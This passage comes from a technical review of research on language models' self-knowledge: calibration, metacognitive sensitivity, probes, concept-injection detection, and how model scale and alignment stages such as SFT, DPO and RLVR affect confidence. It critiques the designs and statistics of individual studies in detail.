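The answers the models had to judge also changed with model size. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong among small models' answers than among large models' answers. Larger models therefore had a harder task when judging their own answers, and the trend may understate their improvement. On programming problems the bias favoured small models, which almost never succeeded and could score well by giving every answer a low probability. Performance was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between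 the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. A model that is right 2% of the time and always assigns 2% scores about 0.02. A model that is right half the time, and assigns 80% to every right answer and 20% to every wrong one, scores 0.04, even though only this second model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. After training on trivia alone, larger models were generally better at predicting their success on other tasks. To check whether the predictions reflected more than how hard the questions were in general, they compared two 12B models with different pretraining data on the questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave itself an average probability of knowing the answer of 46–48% on the questions that only it got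 right, and 41% on those that only the other did. This is some evidence that each model's predictions reflect its own knowledge in particular, but they ran the check at only one size, so it can't show whether this effect grows with scale.

### Signals inside the model

More recently, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for self-knowledge in models' internal activity. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to tell from this activity whether a model was about to recall a fact, such as a film's director. They used Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same data in the same order. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked most of the correct tokens among its top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if it ranked most of them in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary.

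| Pythia model | Accuracy of always guessing the more common class | Probe accuracy | Gain | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| 1.4B | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 | 0.86 |
| 12B | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 0.85 |

The probe's accuracy does not rise with model size. Its gain over guessing does rise steadily, and Tamoyan and colleagues present this as evidence that larger models have a more robust signal. But the gain grows because larger models know more of the facts, so always guessing "forgotten" works less well. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on how common each class is, is flat from 1.4B parameters upwards. Some minimum size or amount of computation seems necessary, since the 70M model has almost no signal. Tamoyan and colleagues also conclude that the signal's strength is not proportional to scale.

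Probe accuracy followed a similar pattern over training. In checkpoints of the 1.4B model, it started at chance, rose quickly and levelled off early. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and a larger model might make better use of the same information.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger effect of size in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3 models the same task with six pairs of contrasting introductions, such as "You are a mathematical expert" and "You are a small model that often makes mistakes", and trained probes to identify which introduction of a pair the prompt contained. In the 0.6B model, the probes were 66–71% accurate on four pairs, including those about whether the model was being graded and how capable it was. They were 55% accurate on the pair about the audience and 50% accurate,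 the level of chance, on the pair about whether to be factual or creative. Accuracy on all six pairs was 80–88% at 14B and close to 100% at 30B.

These results concern how a model represents information in the prompt about its situation. A model could represent "you often make mistakes" perfectly and still be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong. Li and colleagues also describe a threshold at around 10 billion parameters, but they tested only one model below 14 billion, so any threshold could be much lower.

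The result also depends on how size is measured. The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the 14B model uses all of its parameters. When the models are ordered by active parameters, average probe accuracy rises from 63% at 0.6B to almost 100% at 3B, then falls to 85% at 14B. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, averaged only 74%, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the training recipe and architecture matter too. But its six scores (43%, 71% three times, 86% and 100%) are all multiples of one seventh, to the nearest percent. This suggests that they may come from as few as seven test prompts, although the study reports 400 prompts per contrast.

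### When the smallest model does best

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the digit-manipulation study mentioned earlier, covered 17 models from five series. Reasoning ability rose reliably with size, but in some families the smallest models had the highest metacognitive sensitivity. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' long, nearly deterministic reasoning, which improves their answers but makes those answers harder for the models to judge.

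They then trained small models on the large models' reasoning, and the small models' sensitivity fell too. This result is more informative than the ranking because the small models' size did not change. It suggests that the style of reasoning can lower sensitivity without any increase in parameters. A small model distilled from a large one may therefore share its weaknesses, which would hide a real effect of size in comparisons within a model family.

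Distillation can also improve one kind of self-knowledge while harming another. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distilling medical reasoning into a model made its answers more accurate and better calibrated, but added errors to its reasoning. The model hedged about as often as before, so its overall level of caution no longer matched its error rate. Steps with hedging words were still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, compared with 25 points before distillation.

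Rankings of released models also give little support to a simple rule that more capable models know themselves better. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes its rankings of 20 models on accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity as approximately inverted. That may be too strong, since GLM-5 ranked first on accuracy and was still ninth of the 20 on sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the description better, ranking thirteenth on accuracy and second on sensitivity.

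### Training a small model to notice injections

If small models lack an ability that larger ones have, they may be too small for it, or ordinary training may not have taught it to them. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tried to separate these explanations using concept injection.

The researchers first found that asking a small model whether it detects an injected thought is not a reliable test. In Llama-3.1-8B, an injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about the injection or about whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore showed models several numbered sentences, injected a concept while the model processed one of them, and asked which sentence it was, a question that a general tendency to say "yes" does not help answer. With five sentences, where chance is 20%, the untrained 1B Llama model did no better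 than chance even at its best settings. The 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88%.

Hahami and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples with ten sentences, where chance accuracy is 10%. The table gives average accuracy over many layers and injection strengths.

| Llama model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

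A model with 1 billion parameters can evidently do the task, so large scale is not necessary for it. The same training with random vectors in place of concepts raised the model's accuracy only to 14.9%, so it had not merely learned the answer format. Scale may still matter under ordinary training, where the larger models had acquired some of the ability without any examples of the task. The experiment also does not show that small models learn better, because the injections had the same nominal strengths in every model, and a given strength may disturb a small model more.

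It is also unclear how general the new ability is. Hahami and colleagues tested whether the models could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, which they had not been trained to do. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, which they describe as generalisation. Chance is 50%, so on average the model went from usually choosing the wrong sentence to performing at about chance. It did reach 100% at the best combination of layer and strength, compared with 49.9% before training, so some ability transferred. Testing whether the training also helps a model recognise its wrong answers would require measuring AUROC2 before and after.

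### Varying training time within one run

Researchers can also study scale by following a model of fixed size through pretraining. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) does this with published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. If a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge, that confidence should change as the model learns some facts and forgets others during training.

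Most questions are a poor test of this, because a model tends to get the same ones right throughout training. Wang and colleagues showed this by applying an early checkpoint's confidence in its answers to later checkpoints. That confidence separated the later checkpoints' right and wrong trivia answers with an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the later checkpoints' own confidence, computed from the probability they gave to their answers.

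Wang and colleagues therefore built "knowledge contrast sets", which contain only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. Outdated confidence can't show which checkpoint is right, because it is the same for both. They gave equal weight to facts the model had learned and facts it had forgotten, so that a general rise in confidence during training would not look like self-knowledge. Excluding ties, the checkpoint with the right answer was more confident in the following share of cases, where chance is 50%.

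| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 65% | 67% |
| Marin 8B | 63% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 68% | 66% |

All three models' confidence tracked changes in their knowledge to some extent. On the full question sets, Olmo 3 32B had a slightly higher area under the curve than the 7B model for both trivia and Jeopardy, but on the contrast sets it did better on one and slightly worse on the other. The contrast sets also contain different questions for each model, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of size.

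Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints to state their confidence by training a small set of added weights. For Olmo 3 7B, added weights trained on the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining worked almost as well on the final model as those trained on the final model (0.87 and 0.89 on the full set). But added weights trained on the final model scored only 0.67 on the early checkpoint, compared with 0.86 for weights trained on that checkpoint. This is plausibly because signals of knowledge that appear early remain in the model while later training adds new ones, which would fit the early appearance of the signal in Pythia.

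Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture, developer and starting weights, which removes many confounders. But they differ in more than the number of training tokens, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and may change the mix of texts along the way. A checkpoint from halfway through a run therefore differs from a model that the developer planned to train on half as many tokens.

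### Total and direct effects

A larger model usually knows more, and this alone can improve its self-knowledge scores. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions unlike those in training, the predictions mostly followed how strongly the model favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. Yax and colleagues point out that the strength of this preference is a better guide to correctness in more competent models, because the option they consistently favour is more often right.

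In the following invented example, both models answer 100 questions and are confident whenever they strongly favour one option.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Doubtful and right | Doubtful and wrong | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 36 | 24 | 10 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Large | 72 | 8 | 5 | 15 | 0.79 |

The large model has a much higher AUROC2 although it judges itself by the same rule. If the models differ only in size, the total effect of size is 0.12. The direct effect is the difference that would remain if both models had the same accuracy:

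total effect = E[Y(large)] − E[Y(small)]

direct effect at accuracy a = E[Y(large, a)] − E[Y(small, a)],

where Y is the self-knowledge score. Someone who has to decide which of a model's answers to check should care about the total effect, and a researcher who studies self-monitoring itself about the direct one.

The direct effect of scale is hard to measure because researchers can't set a model's accuracy directly. Comparing models that happen to be equally accurate can create a false effect. Suppose that size and clean training data each raise accuracy by 10 points, but only clean data improves AUROC2. A small model trained on clean data would then be as accurate as a large model trained on unclean data but have a higher AUROC2, so size would appear to lower AUROC2 even though it has no effect on it.

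| Model | Data | Accuracy | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 50% | 0.70 |
| Small | Clean | 60% | 0.75 |
| Large | Ordinary | 60% | 0.70 |
| Large | Clean | 70% | 0.75 |

Models trained on the same data have the same AUROC2 here regardless of size, so size has no effect. But among the models with 60% accuracy, the large one scores 0.05 lower. A large model that is no more accurate than a small one probably has some disadvantage, in this case worse data, so comparing models at equal accuracy wrongly attributes the effect of the data to size. A regression that controls for accuracy but not data quality has the same problem.

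Training both sizes on the same data removes this bias. The researcher can then give the larger model harder questions until the two are equally accurate, but harder questions may also be of a different kind. Alternatively, the researcher could build a contrast set of questions that only one of the two models gets right, with each model right on half of them, and test whether the model with the right answer is more confident. Both models would then face the same questions with equal accuracy, but the result would apply only to questions on which they disagree.

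### A cleaner experiment, and its limits

To separate parameters from training tokens, an experimenter has to vary both. The numbers in this grid are the relative computation for each run.

| Parameters | 100B tokens | 300B tokens | 900B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3B | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 9B | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Each row shows the effect of more text at a fixed model size, and each column shows the effect of more parameters with the same text. The three runs that use 9 units of computation show whether adding parameters or adding text improves self-knowledge more for the same amount of computation. Every run needs its own learning-rate schedule and several seeds. With three seeds, the grid takes 507 units, about six times as much as its largest single run.

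All the models should train on the same mix of texts, and none should train on another's output. The learning rate should differ, however, because the best rate depends on a model's size, and one that suits the 1B model could work poorly for the 9B one. The experimenter can decide in advance on a rule for choosing the rate and apply it to every size.

Even a perfect grid of small models may not predict what happens in large ones. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that training on reasoning traces reliably improved task accuracy only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, though it did not measure self-knowledge. An experiment limited to smaller models would have missed most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues describe work by Advani that suggests a similar threshold of 7 to 9 billion parameters, below which prompting a reasoning model to reflect on its work can do harm.

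Results about self-knowledge can also change with size. Wang and colleagues tested an outside model, built on Qwen3-8B, that judges other models' answers. On the contrast sets, it did about as well for Olmo 3 7B as confidence weights trained on the checkpoints being tested, but it did much worse than such weights for the 32B model, probably because it knew fewer of the answers. Someone who had studied only the 7B model might have concluded that self-knowledge adds nothing to an outsider's judgement. The tests may also work differently on models of different sizes. Hahami and colleagues found a general bias towards "yes" in an 8B model, but Lindsey's control questions showed no such bias in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

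Ackerman found that newer frontier models do better, which suggests that scale may continue to help, but those models differ in much besides size. A better check is to fit the trend on the smaller models in a grid, publish a prediction for the largest, and only then test it. If the trend fails to hold from 3B to 9B, there is little reason to trust it at a hundred times the size.

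## Following one model through the stages of alignment training

When a developer publishes both a base model and the assistant built from it, researchers can test the same model before and after alignment training. The two versions share their architecture, size and pretraining, so any difference in self-knowledge must come from the alignment training or from the test itself. The test can create a difference because researchers usually prompt base models and assistants differently.

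The best-known result of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used the probability of each answer letter as its confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The two versions scored about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, so GPT-4 seems to have lost calibration without losing knowledge. But OpenAI disclosed little about the training beyond its use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so outsiders could not tell which part of it caused the loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites GPT-4 for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

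### Confident errors before and after

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, made the comparison with five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these counts.

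| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% | 23% |

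A calibrated model should get at most 5% of such answers wrong. All five base models meet this standard and none of the instruct models do. But the increase in errors makes the deterioration look worse than it is, because the instruct models also gave many more correct answers with this confidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave about four times as many confident answers after alignment training, and the share that were wrong also rose about fourfold, which together account for the 16-fold increase in errors.

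The result concerns calibration, and metacognitive sensitivity may not have suffered. The aligned Llama model was at least 95% confident in 49% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, compared with 11% and 0.4% for the base model. To compare their sensitivity, we would need to lower the base model's confidence threshold until 5% of its wrong answers met it, then check whether more or less than 49% of its right answers did. Which model is more sensitive can depend on the questions, as it did for Cacioli's Llama 3 pair.

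Huang and colleagues report that agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an area under the curve of 0.78 in base models and only 0.51 in instruct models. But the second figure is close to their results for only those answers with at least 95% confidence (0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen). Those answers hardly vary when the model repeats them, so agreement can do little to separate right from wrong. If the 0.78 and 0.51 come from different selections of answers, the difference between them doesn't show a loss of sensitivity.

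Accuracy, measured by string matching, also fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. This explains little of the rise in confident errors, since Mistral's total number of wrong answers grew by only 22%. Almost all the confident errors were real, as two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493. The annotators did not check the less confident answers, so some of the fall in accuracy could still come from string matching wrongly rejecting correct answers.

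The direction of the change is the same everywhere, but the exact ratios are less trustworthy, because the base models make so few confident errors that a small change in the setup can double or halve the ratio. The Llama-3.1-8B base model made 23, 38 or 63 confident errors, depending on the table. In an appendix to the same study, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, a factor of 10 rather than 35. Accuracy also rises after alignment training in that appendix, for example from 28.5% to 38.2% for Mistral on PopQA.

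### How much of the change comes from the chat format

Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Base models normally receive plain text, so a before-and-after comparison often changes the format along with the weights. Huang and colleagues also tested three instruct models without the template to separate the effect of the format from that of the weights. The table shows the number of confident errors.

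| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template | Weights' share of the added errors | Weights' share on a ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Whether this is right depends on whether one counts the added errors or compares the factors by which errors grew. Llama's confident errors rose by 619, of which the new weights added 90, or 15%, and the template added 529. But the new weights multiplied the errors by 6 and the template multiplied them by 5.9, which makes the two about equally important. On this second scale, the weights' share is the logarithm of their factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. By count, the weights account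 for barely more than half of the added errors in Mistral and much less than half in the other two models. The counts are the relevant measure for estimating how many confident errors users will see.

Both calculations also assume that the weights changed first and the template second. A complete design would have a fourth condition, the base model with the chat template. If Llama's base model made 100 confident errors in that condition, changing the weights with the template in place would add 537 errors, or 87% of the total increase, compared with 15% when the weights change without the template. If it made 18, as it did without the template, the template would cause errors only in combination with the new weights. A base model may respond oddly to a format it has rarely or never seen, but the fourth condition would still narrow down the explanation.

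The three prompts also differ in more than the template. The base models were told to reply with only the name and were shown two worked examples. With the template, the instruct models received the instruction but not the examples. Without the template, they received neither, although Huang and colleagues describe this prompt as identical to the base models'. An instruct model without the instruction might answer in a full sentence, which can lower its average token probability and hide some confident errors. The estimated share due to the weights could then be too low. The Mistral figures (1,630 confident errors and 8,973 confident right answers) also match those for a version that Huang and colleagues had trained further themselves, so the test may not have used Mistral's own release.

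Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran the same three conditions on six pairs of models and measured calibration error on MMLU. The average error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models without the template and 0.22 with it. The change in weights accounts for 83% of the increase, though the share ranges from 43% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99% for Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the higher error. The template may matter less in this study because the models answered by choosing a letter, so the length and style of their answers couldn't change. This study also didn't test the base models with the template.

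A second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues shows one way the format affects confidence. They gave each instruct model a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the method, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. They call this an ownership bias. But they put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and the model would not have chosen most of them. The bias therefore depends on where the answer appears in the conversation, whether or not the model would have written it.

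### When alignment training appears to help

Some comparisons show improvement rather than harm. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3 in several sizes on MMLU-Pro. The instruct versions had lower calibration error and a higher area under the curve. This held for token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging words such as "probably", which a separate model scored. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in Qwen3 4B and from 0.04 to 0.14 in Qwen3 30B.

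The tests differ in ways that could reverse the result. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, an answer, a numerical rating and hedging language in a single reply, and excluded replies that did not follow the format. Instruct models, unlike base models, have been trained to follow such requests. The reasoning may also affect the result. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered at once, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. A comparison that allows reasoning therefore starts from a less well calibrated base model. Settling the matter would require testing the same Qwen3 pairs on the same questions with both kinds of prompt.

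### Recognising one's own writing

A base model may be unable to take a test at all, which is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar format. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a model can tell its own writing from a person's. They used three sets of summaries and one set of continuations of existing texts, with about 1,000 items in each. In the harder version, the model was given one text at a time and had to say whether it had written that text. The score was how often "yes" had a higher probability after the model's own text than after the person's, so guessing would score 50%.

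Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 57%, 61% and 66% on three of the sets, and 52% on the fourth, which is indistinguishable from chance. The base model scored between 48% and 51% on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the instruct model became familiar with its own output during post-training. The model did not seem to rely on how predictable it found a text. It did not rely only on length either, because in a side-by-side test it still recognised its own text after they had trimmed all the texts to the same length. With trimmed texts, however, it could barely distinguish its own writing from that of other AI assistants, so it may have learned to recognise how assistants write in general rather than its own style.

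The base model's failure is harder to interpret. Its training hasn't taught it that "you" refers to the program producing the reply, so it could have the relevant information and still fail. Each model also judged its own texts, so the base model's task was harder if it writes more like the humans whose text it was trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery could address this by having each model judge the other's texts as well. If the base model could tell the instruct model's summaries from the human ones but didn't claim them as its own, it would be failing to connect the summaries to itself.

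### Measuring after every stage

The comparison so far treats alignment training as a single step, but a few developers publish the model after each stage. Huang and colleagues used two such sequences. Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. Zephyr, built on Mistral-7B, went through SFT and DPO. First-token entropy, the last column, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

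| Model and stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Tokens per answer | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3: base | 63 | 4% | about 3 | 3.6 |
| Tülu 3: after SFT | 258 | 8% | about 3 | 2.8 |
| Tülu 3: after DPO | 621 | 12% | 3 to 4 | 2.2 |
| Tülu 3: after RLVR | 852 | 13% | about 3 | 1.9 |
| Zephyr: base | 186 | 6% | about 3 | 3.1 |
| Zephyr: after SFT | 13 | 14% | 10 to 13 | 2.0 |
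| Zephyr: after DPO | 655 | 17% | 29 to 41 | 0.7 |

In Tülu 3, confident errors rose at every stage. DPO added the most (363), but SFT multiplied them by the largest factor (4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR), so which stage did the most harm again depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or relative terms.

Zephyr's confident errors almost vanished after SFT and then rose fiftyfold. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer answers. After SFT the model replied in sentences, and it assigned lower probability to words such as "The" and "official" because other phrasings were possible. This pulled its average confidence below the 95% threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

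Longer answers can also raise a model's average confidence. If a model gives the crucial name in its answer a probability of 50% and every other token a probability of 100%, its average confidence is 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, in a three-token answer and 0.5^(1/40), or 98%, in a forty-token one. Zephyr's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens after DPO, so the model may have been quite unsure about some of its 655 confident errors. The first token of a sentence often reveals nothing about the answer, so first-token entropy does not solve this problem, contrary to what Huang and colleagues suggest. Tülu 3 is the better evidence because its answers stayed short throughout.

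Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring confidence in an answer's meaning. They ask a model the same question 50 times, group the replies that give the same answer in any wording, and take the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. In a similar Zephyr sequence, the base and SFT models were better calibrated by this measure than the DPO model, which was clearly miscalibrated. Two different measures therefore show worse calibration after DPO in Zephyr, but only Tülu 3 clearly shows harm from SFT.

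### Why the training objective might matter

Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why the stages might differ. Their argument builds on the way the pretraining penalty favours calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Its average penalty is 0.67 if it gives its answer a probability of 60%, and raising the probability to 90% would increase it to

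−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98.

An overconfident model could therefore reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. This fits the poor calibration of base models that reason before answering, because they often can't predict where the reasoning will lead.

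SFT uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so the theory also predicts calibration after SFT, but only on questions like those in the training data. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise in Tülu 3 to the penalty itself, because it treats one answer as correct and penalizes the model for spreading its probability. That can't be the whole explanation, since pretraining does the same and produces calibrated models. The data is a more likely cause, for example if it contains mostly confident answers or facts the model never learned.

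DPO has a different objective. For each pair of answers, the penalty is

−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

and m measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. It keeps falling, so widening the gap always helps a little. Huang and colleagues argue that this drives models to extreme confidence. But the gap is between two answers in the training data, and the step from there to a trivia question is a hypothesis. The argument also treats each pair separately. If similar pairs had opposite preferences, widening one gap would narrow the other, and training would settle at a moderate value.

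The size of the effect depends on how long the model is trained. Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO on the same preference pairs for up to ten passes. It made 1,615 confident errors at the start, 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Accuracy fell from 47.6% after one pass to 43.8% after eight. When they capped the gap, the model made only 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy, which supports their explanation. One pass of DPO had almost no effect on this model, although DPO more than doubled the confident errors in Tülu 3.

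### What a sequence of stages cannot separate

Tülu 3's DPO stage differs from its SFT stage in objective, data and amount of training. The 363 extra confident errors are the combined effect of all three, and the same objective with other preference pairs might have added none. Comparing Tülu 3 with Zephyr doesn't separate these effects, because the two models differ in all three and in their base models. The next section describes OLMo checkpoints that researchers tested with concept injection after each stage, and the same caution applies to them.

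Each stage also starts from the model that the previous one produced, so the rise from 621 to 852 is the effect of RLVR on a model that DPO had already made more confident. The same RLVR training might have had a larger or smaller effect on the SFT checkpoint. Dividing the total increase among SFT, DPO and RLVR therefore has the same problem as dividing the gap between two models in the example of the penalty for wrong guesses and the richer pretraining texts. The figure for each stage applies to this order of training and would change with another.

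The remedy is to train several sequences from the same base model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this for political and social opinions, not for self-knowledge. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers, and built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the answers came from one group. They then trained three base models along five paths:

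- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question several times and training strengthens the answers that score better than the rest. Every path began with SFT because the models first had to learn to reply with an option's number. All the stages used the same survey questions, so the data varied less between methods than in Tülu 3.

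On questions that the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, for example, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. The exaggeration was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and remained strong when DPO came after. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model choose the same option almost every time. GRPO learns from differences in score between a model's answers, so it learns little when the answers are all the same. This may be relevant to Tülu 3, where DPO lowered the first-token entropy before RLVR began.

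They also tested how much of an earlier preference survives later training, using 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different political leanings. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set could make any of them neutral. After DPO on a balanced set, the models stayed close to their original leanings. Some training paths that included GRPO could not make the most partisan models neutral with any data mixture. If confidence behaves similarly, a model that becomes overconfident during SFT may remain overconfident after later stages, even if those stages would not have caused overconfidence themselves.

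Two models with the same final score may still differ because of their training history. In one test, Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to change the answers of models trained in two stages, without retraining them. They changed 10% of the answers from models that had started neutral and become Republican, and 2% from models that were Republican after both stages. A study of self-knowledge should therefore check whether a good calibration score stays good when the prompt changes.

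### Applying the five paths to self-knowledge

An experimenter could build all the training data from one pool of factual questions. The SFT examples would give an answer and a confidence rating, the preference pairs would favour ratings that fit the model's actual record, and the reward in GRPO would depend on both the answer and the rating. The experimenter would then test every model on other questions, using the same prompt for each model. The following AUROC2 scores are invented.

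| Path | AUROC2 | Effect of the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.75 | |
| SFT, DPO | 0.72 | DPO after SFT: −0.03 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.79 | GRPO after SFT: +0.04 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.74 | GRPO after DPO: +0.02 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.73 | DPO after GRPO: −0.06 |

If a developer published only the fourth path and its checkpoints, readers would see that DPO caused a drop of 0.03 and GRPO then recovered 0.02. The other paths show that the gain from GRPO is twice as large without DPO before it, and that the drop from DPO is twice as large after GRPO. Each method's effect therefore depends on the training that came before it, so a report of either effect needs to describe that training.

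The longer paths also involve more training, so the experiment needs a control that repeats SFT for as many steps as the added stage. Testing the base model on the same prompts, with and without the chat template, would show what SFT itself changed. Because the paths share their early stages, five training stages produce all five models. Three seeds would require 15 stages, each using much less compute than pretraining.

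Tülu 3 is an even easier place to start, because its training data and intermediate weights are public. A researcher could skip DPO, apply the RLVR stage directly to the SFT checkpoint and count the confident errors. If they rose from 258 to only about 350, DPO would have to account for most of the 852 in the finished model, either directly or by changing what RLVR did. If they rose to 800, removing DPO would do little to prevent them.

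## Changing one ingredient of alignment training at a time

Each stage of alignment training introduces a new objective, new data and more training at the same time. To find out which of these matters, an experimenter can train several copies of one checkpoint, called arms, that differ in only one respect. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran an unusually complete experiment of this kind on concept injection. They conclude that preference training lets a model report injections reliably and that supervised fine-tuning does not.

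### Detections and false alarms

To make the vector for a concept such as bread, Macar and colleagues had the model read "Tell me about bread", recorded the activity in one layer and subtracted the average activity for 100 unrelated words. They then tested the model by adding this vector to the same layer at a chosen strength. In the prompt, they told the model that a researcher would inject a thought in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each reply and counted a detection only if the reply was coherent and claimed to notice an injected thought.

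Control trials, in which nothing is injected, are needed to show whether a model's reports depend on the injection. The base model of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of injection trials but also in 42% of control trials, so its claims are not evidence that it could detect injections. Google's finished assistant detected 38% of injections and raised no false alarms. Alignment training hardly changed the number of correct reports but removed the false ones.

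OLMo 3.1 32B is available after each stage of its training, so Macar and colleagues could see at which stage this happened. The base model and the SFT checkpoint both raised many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. After DPO, false alarms fell to around zero, and some detections remained. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO.

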